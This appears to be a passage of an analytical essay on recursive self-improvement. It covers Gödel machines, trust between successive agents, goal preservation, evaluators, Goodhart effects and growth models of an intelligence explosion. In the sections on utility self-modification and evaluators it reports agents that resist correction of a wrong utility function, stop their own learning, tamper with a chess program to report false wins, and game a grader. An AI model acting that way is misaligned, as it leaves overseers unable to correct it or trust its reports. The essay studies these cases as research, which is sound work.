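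METR has also introduced a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

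"Twice as capable" has no clear meaning, because the size of an improvement depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On Epoch's index, the same step is 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. "Exponential" is likewise meaningful only when it describes a named quantity, such as hours or dollars. The exponential growth of the time horizon therefore doesn't show that capability has grown exponentially.

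Claims about acceleration also depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became 90% faster in 2024 on its index, but only 40% faster on METR's time horizon. The tests themselves may account for part of both increases. Newer benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, so steady progress could look faster on them, though the essay that makes this argument describes the evidence as far from conclusive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, a figure that also depends on the units of an index.

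Anyone who claims that gains compound therefore has to say what is growing. As Ord remarks, many models of an intelligence explosion describe efficiency rather than intelligence, and efficiency has a usable scale. If each halving of the compute needed for a given result takes less time than the last, efficiency gains are accelerating, however intelligence is scaled. How much more intelligent the resulting systems would be is a separate question.

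## Improving a system and improving it toward a specified objective

An AI company that halves the compute it needs for a given result has improved its training method toward one stated objective, but the new method may be no better for anything else. People also use "improvement" to mean a broader gain in abilities that would serve many purposes, and they can easily shift from one meaning to the other when arguing about recursive self-improvement.

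An objective is a rule that gives each possible outcome a value. A change improves a system toward an objective if we should expect the changed system, acting on the goal it has, to bring about outcomes of higher value. A change makes a system more capable if the system would do better at many different objectives when given each one, including objectives it may never receive.

Suppose an office receives email only in English. If its spam filter learns to read French, the filter becomes more capable but stops only as much spam as before. If an engineer then removes that ability to make the filter run faster, it becomes less capable but better at its job. A change can also improve both capability and performance at the job. A filter that learns to recognise forged addresses will stop more spam, and the same ability would help catch fraud.

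### A machine that proves its own improvements

The clearest design for a system that improves itself toward a specified objective is the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it would work:

1. The designer writes a utility function into the machine at the start. This is its objective in mathematical form, for example the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.
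2. The designer also writes in a set of axioms. They describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designer knows about the environment, the utility function and the machine's entire initial program.
3. One part of the initial program deals with the environment, and can be any ordinary learning method. Another part, the proof searcher, systematically tries out ways of constructing proofs from the axioms.
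4. The proof searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof of one particular theorem. The theorem states that switching to the rewrite at a given moment has higher expected utility than carrying on with the present program.
5. If the machine finds such a proof in time, it runs the rewrite, which may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proof only has to establish which option is better, not how good either one is. For instance, it may be easy to show that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

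Schmidhuber proves that a machine can take the first provable improvement without giving up a better one it could expect to find by waiting. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 100 if it never changes, and a certain rewrite would raise this to 110. If it keeps its present program, however, it also keeps searching, and suppose that further searching would bring the expected total to 118. Switching now is then worse than continuing, so the theorem the machine needs to prove before switching is false. It will find no proof of that theorem as long as its axioms are consistent and describe the situation correctly. Any rewrite the machine does make is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, which is what Schmidhuber means by calling the rewrites "globally optimal".

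The phrase is a weaker claim than it may seem, because an optimal rewrite in this sense only has to beat what the machine could expect from its own search, with the proof searcher and resources it has. It need not be the best possible program. The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove in the time available. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine would never find a proof, so the theorem does not guarantee even one improvement, let alone a series of growing ones.

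The theorem shows that a rewrite is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, and it holds for any utility function that someone can write down formally. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has to find a short route through a network, and its reward is 1 divided by the route's length. A second machine could start with the same software except for a utility function that rewards long routes. Every rewrite that either machine made would be optimal by its own utility function, but progress for one may well be decline for the other. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either objective.

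An optimal rewrite doesn't have to make a Gödel machine more capable, either. Schmidhuber writes that in some environments the machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". If its best option is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments uninteresting, but the deletion satisfies the theorem as well as any other rewrite, and it ends the self-improvement. In another environment, a machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building itself faster hardware. Whether a Gödel machine adds to itself or deletes parts of itself depends on its objective and its environment.

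### Trusting a successor

If a rewrite contains its own proof searcher, it will make further rewrites. The Gödel machine has to prove that the first rewrite is worthwhile, taking all these later changes into account without knowing what they will be. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines a difficulty that arises when one reasoning system has to approve another like it.

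Suppose an AI system acts only after it has proved from its axioms that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance it would hardly need a successor. It has to reason in general terms:

- The successor will take an action only if these axioms prove that the action is safe.
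- Whatever these axioms prove is true.
- Therefore the successor's actions will be safe.

The system cannot prove the middle step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only if it can also prove S. For example, a system that proved "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, since 0 is not 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system that can express basic arithmetic.

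A system with strong axioms can often prove that weaker axioms are trustworthy, so it could approve a successor that uses them. But that successor could approve only one that is weaker still. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving system needs.

Simply letting the system trust its successors can cause a different problem, which *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it concludes that it doesn't need to, because tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. In the paper's formal model, naive designs either procrastinate like this or fail to approve obviously safe rewrites, and the known solutions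 are partial.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered technical ways around the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong pointed out, also in 2013, that the obstacle does not apply to a system that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such a system would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) provides some basic results about this kind of trust. In the paper, an earlier version of an agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later version. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it always chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the most interesting theorem, the agent knows only that its later version will decide by the same method, not what it will do.

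The assumptions are strong. Each modification must change how the agent responds in only one situation, and it cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also accurately estimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

They also have to exclude cases in which an agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it makes each choice separately and expects the other to be red, it will pick red both times and earn only $5. Such an agent would have good reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and expect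 even improved versions to remain unrealistic.

Their theorems are also about stability. An agent that trusts its later versions has no reason to interfere with them, but proving this does not help the agent recognise a successor that is better than itself, which recursive self-improvement requires.

Testing a successor avoids the obstacle, and some of Schmidhuber's earlier programs relied on measurement instead of proof. They undid any change to themselves that had not increased their rate of reward. Tests can give wrong results, though, and the errors add up over many rounds. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing its test, about five will get through for every hundred tried.

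*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system whose standard for accepting changes falls between proof and ordinary testing. Each change needs a statistical certificate, which counts against a fixed error budget. The underlying model stays frozen, and the system can modify only a small add-on and the surrounding code. The certificates can therefore only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces, so the guarantee comes with a limit on how far the system can improve.

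### Whether the objective stays fixed

A system that can rewrite all its code might also rewrite its objective. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to preserve their goals. A machine whose goal is to make tea would expect to make less of it if it changed its goal to making coffee. The change is bad by the machine's present goal, so the machine doesn't make it.

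In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and found that it holds only for some agents. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other determines either the agent's utility function or its method of choosing actions at the next step.

Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each one. It discovers a bug, which lets it type a command that changes its utility function to "always 1". To see what it would do, suppose that it normally earns 0.6 a move on average, and that it counts each future move at 90% of the value of the one before. A steady reward of 0.6 is then worth 6 in total, and a steady reward of 1 is worth 10. Suppose also that after the change it would have no reason to play well, and would earn only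 0.1 a move by its original utility function, which is worth 1 in total. The choice now depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

| Agent | Judges future moves by | Expects future moves to come from | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its changed self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
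| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its changed self | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes it because it only cares that its future self will be satisfied. From then on it may care only about staying switched on, or about nothing at all. The ignorant agent judges by the right standard but does not realise that the change will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent to the change and could damage itself by accident.

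Omohundro's argument therefore requires both that an agent foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and that it judges the result by its current goals. Neither condition is guaranteed. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI by reward, can create an incentive for the hedonistic kind of change if the designer builds the agent to maximise whatever its utility is at each step.

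They prove that a realistic agent will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent will not choose to alter its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a definite gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

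Everitt and colleagues list several problems that a realistic agent still causes. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more about what people want, the agent will have a reason to make itself stop learning. It might also stop exploring when exploration lowers its expected score. Although it won't change its utility function, it may tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened.

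The theorem assumes a single agent that rewrites itself, knows exactly what each change would do, and reasons perfectly about it. When an AI company trains a new model, people at the company choose the training objective again, and nothing in the theorem rules out a different one. Whether successive models keep the same objective therefore depends on the company.

### Where the evaluator sits

An improvement loop needs both an objective and an evaluator, and what "improvement" means depends on whether the system can change either one.

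The simplest design has a fixed objective and an outside evaluator. When Claude speeds up training code, a clock and a set of correctness checks determine whether the new code is better, and Claude is not supposed to alter either. Improvement then means a better result on a test that stays the same, so versions can be compared across a series of changes. If version 2 takes 20 minutes and version 5 takes 8, version 5 is better at this task no matter what happened in between. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement. Nearly all the papers in their survey study it, and most use an automatic test to guide the system and people to check the outcome.

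The objective can also stay fixed while the evaluator is part of the system. For example, the Gödel machine's proof searcher belongs to the software it can rewrite, and a language model can grade its own training answers. In these cases, a change counts as an improvement if the system judges that it serves the objective. Someone outside the system could still measure progress toward the objective, so improvement has a direction, but the system will move in that direction only as far as its judgement is sound.

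A model that grades its own answers lacks the protection against bad judgement that the Gödel machine gets from requiring proofs, so its mistakes can reinforce each other. Suppose it slightly overrates answers that sound confident. Training on those grades produces a successor that sounds more confident and may overrate confidence even more when it becomes the judge. Chen and colleagues report that self-rewarding loops learn to exploit their own judges. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided assessment of itself, the weakest, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger.

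A system that revises its own objective is harder to assess, because "improvement" only means that each version is better than the last by the objective the system has at the time. Such a system can improve at every step and still end up where it began, like the company that kept changing how much it valued coding and forecasting.

Such a series has a direction only if some further standard governs the revisions. Schmidhuber allows the Gödel machine to change its utility function only if the new function is provably better according to the old one, so the original function continues to govern the revisions. Similarly, an AI can change its working goals often while keeping the aim of finding out what people want and doing it, and each revision can bring the AI closer to that aim.

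Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. They call such a process divergent in principle and found few attempts at it. This is narrower than Anthropic's definition of RSI. A system that designed one successor after another entirely by itself, using the same outside tests each time, would meet Anthropic's definition without being open-ended.

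Some researchers hope to have AI take over the work of aligning AI, which means making sure it acts in the interests of humanity. Conitzer objects that building the AI for this job would be the last alignment work people do. From then on, the system they started with either is aligned or is not. He allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate human beings faithfully, which would arguably give people a further say, but nobody can build one at present. Clocks and test suites could still measure speed and correctness, but no person would be there to notice if the system was pursuing the wrong objective.

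### When the score rises and the result gets worse

Even an outside evaluator usually measures a stand-in for what people want. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. Similarly, a score that only roughly tracks the intended result tends to become a worse measure of it once an AI system or a person tries to maximise the score.

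Suppose an AI system has 12 hours to write a research report, and its owners want as many new findings as possible. A finding takes three hours. An automatic grader gives 2 points for each finding, but also gives 1 point for each page of background, because longer reports usually seem more thorough. A page of background takes one hour. The first version of the system wastes half its time. Each later version replaces the one before because it gets a higher score:

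| Version | Findings | Background pages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Between versions 1 and 2, the score and the number of findings both double, so the score is a good guide. After that, each step raises the score and lowers the number of findings, until the highest-scoring report contains none. The objective is fixed, the evaluator is outside the system and makes no arithmetic errors, and the series moves in a clear direction, but not the one the owners wanted.

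Version 5 has not necessarily lost any ability, and it might produce four findings again as soon as someone corrected the grader. It may even be more capable than version 2, because it has found that an hour of background earns 1 point and an hour of research earns only two thirds of a point. A less capable system might have missed this difference and gone on producing findings. This makes the problem worse for a loop that works well, because a system that gets better at raising its score also gets better at finding ways to raise it without producing the intended result.

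Goal preservation does not help, because a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' sense would protect the grader's score just as it would protect a well-chosen goal, and so would resist the correction. The owners can discover the problem only by checking something other than the score, in this case the findings themselves. Chen and colleagues admit that their classification takes each system's objective as given and does not cover whether that objective is still the right one.

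### Abilities that help with almost any goal

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might reply that capability can grow without a settled objective. Planning, learning quickly and writing good software are useful for curing diseases, winning at chess and making money. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reasons to seek many of the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Omohundro counts self-improvement among these means and argues that goal-seeking systems in general will tend to model how they work and improve themselves. If so, a system could revise its goals every year and still keep getting better at planning.

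This is a good reply to the claim that self-improvement requires agreement on an ultimate purpose, but it has exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the goal to the stronger one. Hardly anyone would build such strange systems on purpose.

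Modest goals are a more ordinary exception. Extra ability uses time, memory and energy, and a system with a simple job may do that job better without it, as the spam filter did without French. Similarly, cave fish evolved from ancestors that could see, but lost their eyes because eyes take a lot of energy to maintain and are useless in the dark. So an ability helps with a goal only when its benefit outweighs the resources it uses. The reply is strong for demanding goals such as scientific research, where better planning and faster learning will usually help a great deal.

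A system with a reason to improve its planning still needs a way to tell which changes would do so. Most changes to a complicated program make it worse. Suppose that out of every ten changes a system proposes, one raises its ability by 10% and the other nine each lower it by 2%. If it adopts all ten, its ability falls by about 8%. If an evaluator accepts only the good change, its ability rises by 10%. With an evaluator that is wrong about one change in ten, ability still rises by about 7% on average. The evaluator can therefore be imperfect, but without one the system would get worse, however useful better planning would be.

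A loop of self-improvement needs something that makes some versions continue and others stop, but nobody has to write down a purpose for it. Evolution produced the human brain without anyone giving it a goal. The environment does the selecting, as in von Neumann's scheme, so survival and reproduction serve as the evaluator. They also determine which abilities last, as the cave fish show.

To test planning, someone also has to choose particular problems. "More capable" then means "better on these tests", which is a specified objective that a system can learn to satisfy in unintended ways. A varied set of tests makes this harder, because a trick that works on one test will often fail on another.

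The most important ability for recursive self-improvement is AI research, and a company can improve a system's research ability without deciding what the resulting AI is ultimately for. It still needs a way to recognise good research. If each version counts as better only because it builds a better successor, the company can never establish that any version is better, because the answer always depends on the next one. It therefore has to measure at least one version by something else, such as how much compute that version needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

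## When gains compound, fade or meet a limit

Efficiency has a usable scale, so we can ask how it would grow if AI systems kept improving it. Knowing that AI helps to improve AI is not enough to answer this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes in an analysis of catastrophic risk that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". A loop can double the pace of progress without accelerating it further, or it can make each doubling of efficiency quicker than the last.

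### Loop gain

Suppose researchers find an improvement that makes AI research more productive, and the extra research leads to another improvement half as large. That one leads to an improvement a quarter as large as the original, and so on. The loop gain g, the counterpart of k in Fermi's reactor, is then 0.5. The original improvement and everything that follows from it add up to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

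as long as g is below 1. A loop gain of 0.5 gives a total of 2, so the loop doubles the value of the original discovery. A loop gain of 0.9 gives 10. At 1, each improvement leads to another of the same size, and the sum has no bound.

| Loop gain | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | No bound |
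| 1.1 | 6.1 | 1,164 | No bound |

The system improves in every round, whatever the loop gain. After five rounds, loop gains of 0.9 and 1.1 produce totals of 4.1 and 6.1, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After fifty rounds, the total for 1.1 is more than a hundred times the total for 0.9.

A loop gain below 1 can still matter a great deal. With a loop gain of 0.9, each discovery researchers make eventually yields ten discoveries' worth of progress, so progress ends up ten times as fast as it would be without the loop. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year and bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even though the curve would keep its shape. But it would take about 22 rounds to get nine tenths of the full effect, which is 11 years if each round takes six months.

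Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what an AI company's loop gain would depend on. He calls his version a reproduction number, epidemiologists' term for how many people one patient infects. Suppose a small gain in an AI's research ability could make later research 3% more productive, but half of this benefit is lost because people can't check the AI's work fast enough. The same gain also uses up easy improvements, which makes further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the effect fades. If the company speeds up its checking and keeps 80% of the benefit, the number rises to 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2, and the effect grows from round to round.

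In this example the company crosses the threshold without building a more capable model, and Burtsev concludes that self-amplification need not begin at any particular level of capability. He also shows that more compute or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because in his basic model they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. So a steep benchmark curve does not show that progress is self-amplifying, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

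Whether gains compound also depends on sharing between companies. If two companies each have a loop gain of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's, their combined loop gain is 1.2. Burtsev thus shows that a whole industry can amplify its own progress when no single company could. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling ahead.

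### The growth exponent

A constant loop gain is a simplification, because every improvement changes the system that makes the next one. Most models therefore relate the speed of improvement to the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the efficiency of the AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how the pace changes as A grows. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, A grows forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, growth is singular: each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so in the model A doubles infinitely many times in a finite period and reaches infinity on a definite date.

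More exactly, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

| p | Next three doublings, in months | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 17, 24, 34 | 75 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | 14 years | Never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Never |
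| 1.1 | 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Whether p exceeds 1 determines the long-run outcome but matters less for growth over the next decade or two. A thousandfold increase takes no more than 14 years whether p is 0.9 or 1.1, but it takes about 60 years longer at 0.5 than at 0.9. Showing that p is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out growth reaching infinity in finite time, but not the growth that Thorstad doubts.

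### From research effort to the growth exponent

The value of p depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that many models of AI now use:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster, because they get in each other's way and make the same discoveries. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls by 29% every time A doubles.

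With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth slows. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by pointing out that the population had also grown exponentially.

AI changes this because a more efficient AI amounts to more researchers. If a company halves the compute its AI needs for a given piece of research, it can run twice as many copies on the same computers. Following other recent work, Ord assumes that AI does all the research, so that labour equals compute C times efficiency:

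L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is constant and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ > β, that is, when the returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1.

The returns ratio is the number of doublings of efficiency that a company gets for each doubling of its cumulative research input. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. Each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, which supply 1.2 doublings of AI labour, more than the next round needs. If the ratio is 0.8, each round supplies less labour than the next one needs.

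Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find shows that β is above zero. The gains fade only if β is also larger than λ, and only measurements of AI research can settle whether it is.

In this model the returns ratio is also a loop gain. Suppose a company doubles its compute once, which doubles its AI labour. If the ratio is 0.5, the extra research eventually produces half a doubling of efficiency, which adds half a doubling of labour. That labour leads to a further quarter of a doubling, and so on. The total, including the first doubling, is two doublings, so the company ends up with four times the AI labour it would otherwise have had. If the ratio is 0.9, the total is ten doublings, or about a thousand times the labour.

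The gains therefore fade only if compute stops growing. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and compute doubles every year. AI labour then settles into doubling twice a year, and continues at that rate for as long as the company can keep doubling its compute. An outsider watching the company's progress would not see it fade, even though the loop could not sustain itself without the added compute.

Ord uses r for the growth exponent, while Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the returns ratio. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and the growth exponent is 1.3. With a first doubling of 12 months, growth with an exponent of 1.3 reaches infinity after more than five years, but a reader who mistook the ratio of 2 for the exponent would calculate two years.

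### When people still do part of the work

Applying Jones's equation to AI labour assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli drops this assumption and distinguishes gains in efficiency, which provide more AI labour from the same compute, from gains in capability, which let AI do a larger share of the tasks.

Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. By Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, even unlimited AI labour for the other tasks then raises research output at most tenfold. If extra work can partly make up for a shortfall elsewhere, the maximum is higher, for example a hundredfold when Tadepalli's measure of substitution is 0.5. Either way, efficiency gains alone eventually stop raising output. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because spreading the same AI labour over more tasks leaves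 less for each one.

Efficiency and capability therefore each have a returns ratio, and the gains compound only if both ratios are above 1. A ratio of 3 for efficiency can't compensate for 0.8 for capability, because the lower ratio determines growth in the long run. In this model, people's share of research tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, but an explosion is still possible if the share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so compute could still be a bottleneck even if both conditions were met.

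*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes longer loops by describing each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.5%. Multiplying these elasticities gives 0.4. Efficiency also affects research directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If the elasticity of that direct effect is 0.5, adding it gives a total of 0.9, and growth slows because the total is below 1.

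This total is the growth exponent at a particular moment. If better research tools raised the elasticity of 0.5 between capability and research to 0.7, the total would be 1.06, and progress would accelerate without any extra people or compute. The acceleration might not last, because, as Cunningham and colleagues stress, elasticities can change, for instance when people, experiments or data become scarce. Efficiency could even keep accelerating while capability stopped improving, if more efficient training no longer made models better.

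### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), which gives the speed of improvement at each level. Climbing a small step dA takes dA/f(A) of time, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

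t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if f(A) is always positive and this integral is finite. It outpaces every exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit, which is a weaker condition.

The function f(A) = A log A meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Its percentage growth rate, log A, keeps rising, yet the integral is infinite. A similar case in whole doublings shows why. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, with each taking half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If they instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months, the total time has no bound. A thousand doublings take about seven and a half years and a million take about 14. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

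Ord suggests that such a law might arise if each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because a larger community gives its members slightly more to build on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same formula for much the same reason, and because he couldn't see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In continuous equations, though, this kind of growth falls in a very narrow range between exponential and singular growth. Ord admits that a little duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, could easily push growth out of that range.

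### How long a round takes

The zone becomes much wider once a model includes the fact that improvement happens in rounds. A company has to train a successor before the successor can do any research. The generation time is the length of one round, and equations such as dA/dt = kA^p implicitly set it to zero.

Suppose A starts at 1 and doubles in every round, and each round takes six months. A then quadruples every year, which is exponential growth. Now suppose A gains only 1 in every round, but the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 12 months, so A passes every finite level before the year is over.

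| Rounds completed | A doubles every six months | A gains 1 in rounds that keep halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, after 6 months | 2, after 6 months |
| 4 | 16, after 2 years | 5, after 11.25 months |
| 20 | About 1 million, after 10 years | 21, with 30 seconds of the year left |

Only the loop with the shrinking rounds is singular, meaning that A grows to infinity in a finite time, even though each round adds very little. This loop is physically impossible, because by the time A reached 100, a round would have to finish in less time than light takes to cross an atom.

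Ord proves that growth in any loop of this kind is singular exactly when infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. If the time taken by round n shrinks as 1/n, the rounds take infinitely long in total, and growth is never singular, no matter how much each round adds. If the time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, all the rounds fit into a finite time, and growth is singular even if round n adds only 1/n.

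Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. Suppose every round takes six months, but A doubles in the first, quadruples in the second, and then grows 16-fold and 256-fold. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, just as the length of the rounds does in the singular case. Yet there have been only four rounds in two years, and A has reached 32,768. A remains finite at every date, however long this continues. Ord warns against a similar mistake with growth rates. If a measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would not become infinite at any date. After a year, it would have grown about 310-fold.

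The oldest model of this type also depends on each round taking less time than the last. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after that. If this pattern continues, their speed becomes infinite after four years. As Ord notes, the model assumes that each doubling takes no more work than the last, and that factories can produce new chips as quickly as the AIs can design them.

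How quickly software can improve depends on how short training and experiments can become. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, observe that better algorithms have made both more efficient, and suggest that this could continue as AI progress accelerates. Ord expects the time between generations to stop falling at some point. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, while improving how a company trains its models takes months. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but this leaves the model itself unchanged and is likely to run out of improvements soon.

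If the generation time has a minimum and each round raises A by a fixed percentage, growth settles into an exponential. Ord finds this plausible. In his description, AI progress starts at the pace people set and accelerates as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, progress continues as a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off.

Burtsev finds the same kind of limit by a different method. If his reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most half in each cycle, however much research the company does in that time. The company can amplify gains faster only by shortening the cycle or raising the reproduction number.

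### Ceilings

Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. Researchers use singular growth to describe part of the path, as biologists use exponential growth to describe bacteria that still have plenty of food. Because models based on Jones's equation describe efficiency rather than intelligence, infinity in the model would only mean an unlimited supply of AI researchers. They would still lack any ability that present methods can't produce, for example in fields where nobody has a reliable way to rate the answers. But those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so he regards the models as a rough lower bound on what might happen.

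The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. If K is 1,000, the percentage growth rate is 1% below its initial value when A reaches 10, half its initial value at 500, and a tenth of it at 900. Early measurements are almost useless for estimating the ceiling, because when A is 10, ceilings of 1,000 and 1 million give growth rates that differ by only 1%.

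A ceiling doesn't prevent acceleration before A gets near it. Without a ceiling, a growth term of kA² instead of kA would make A infinite in a finite time. With the ceiling still at 1,000, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches 500, when it is about 250 times its starting value. The ceiling removes the infinity from such a model but leaves most of the explosion. The fact that nothing grows forever is therefore a good objection to an intelligence explosion only if the ceiling is low.

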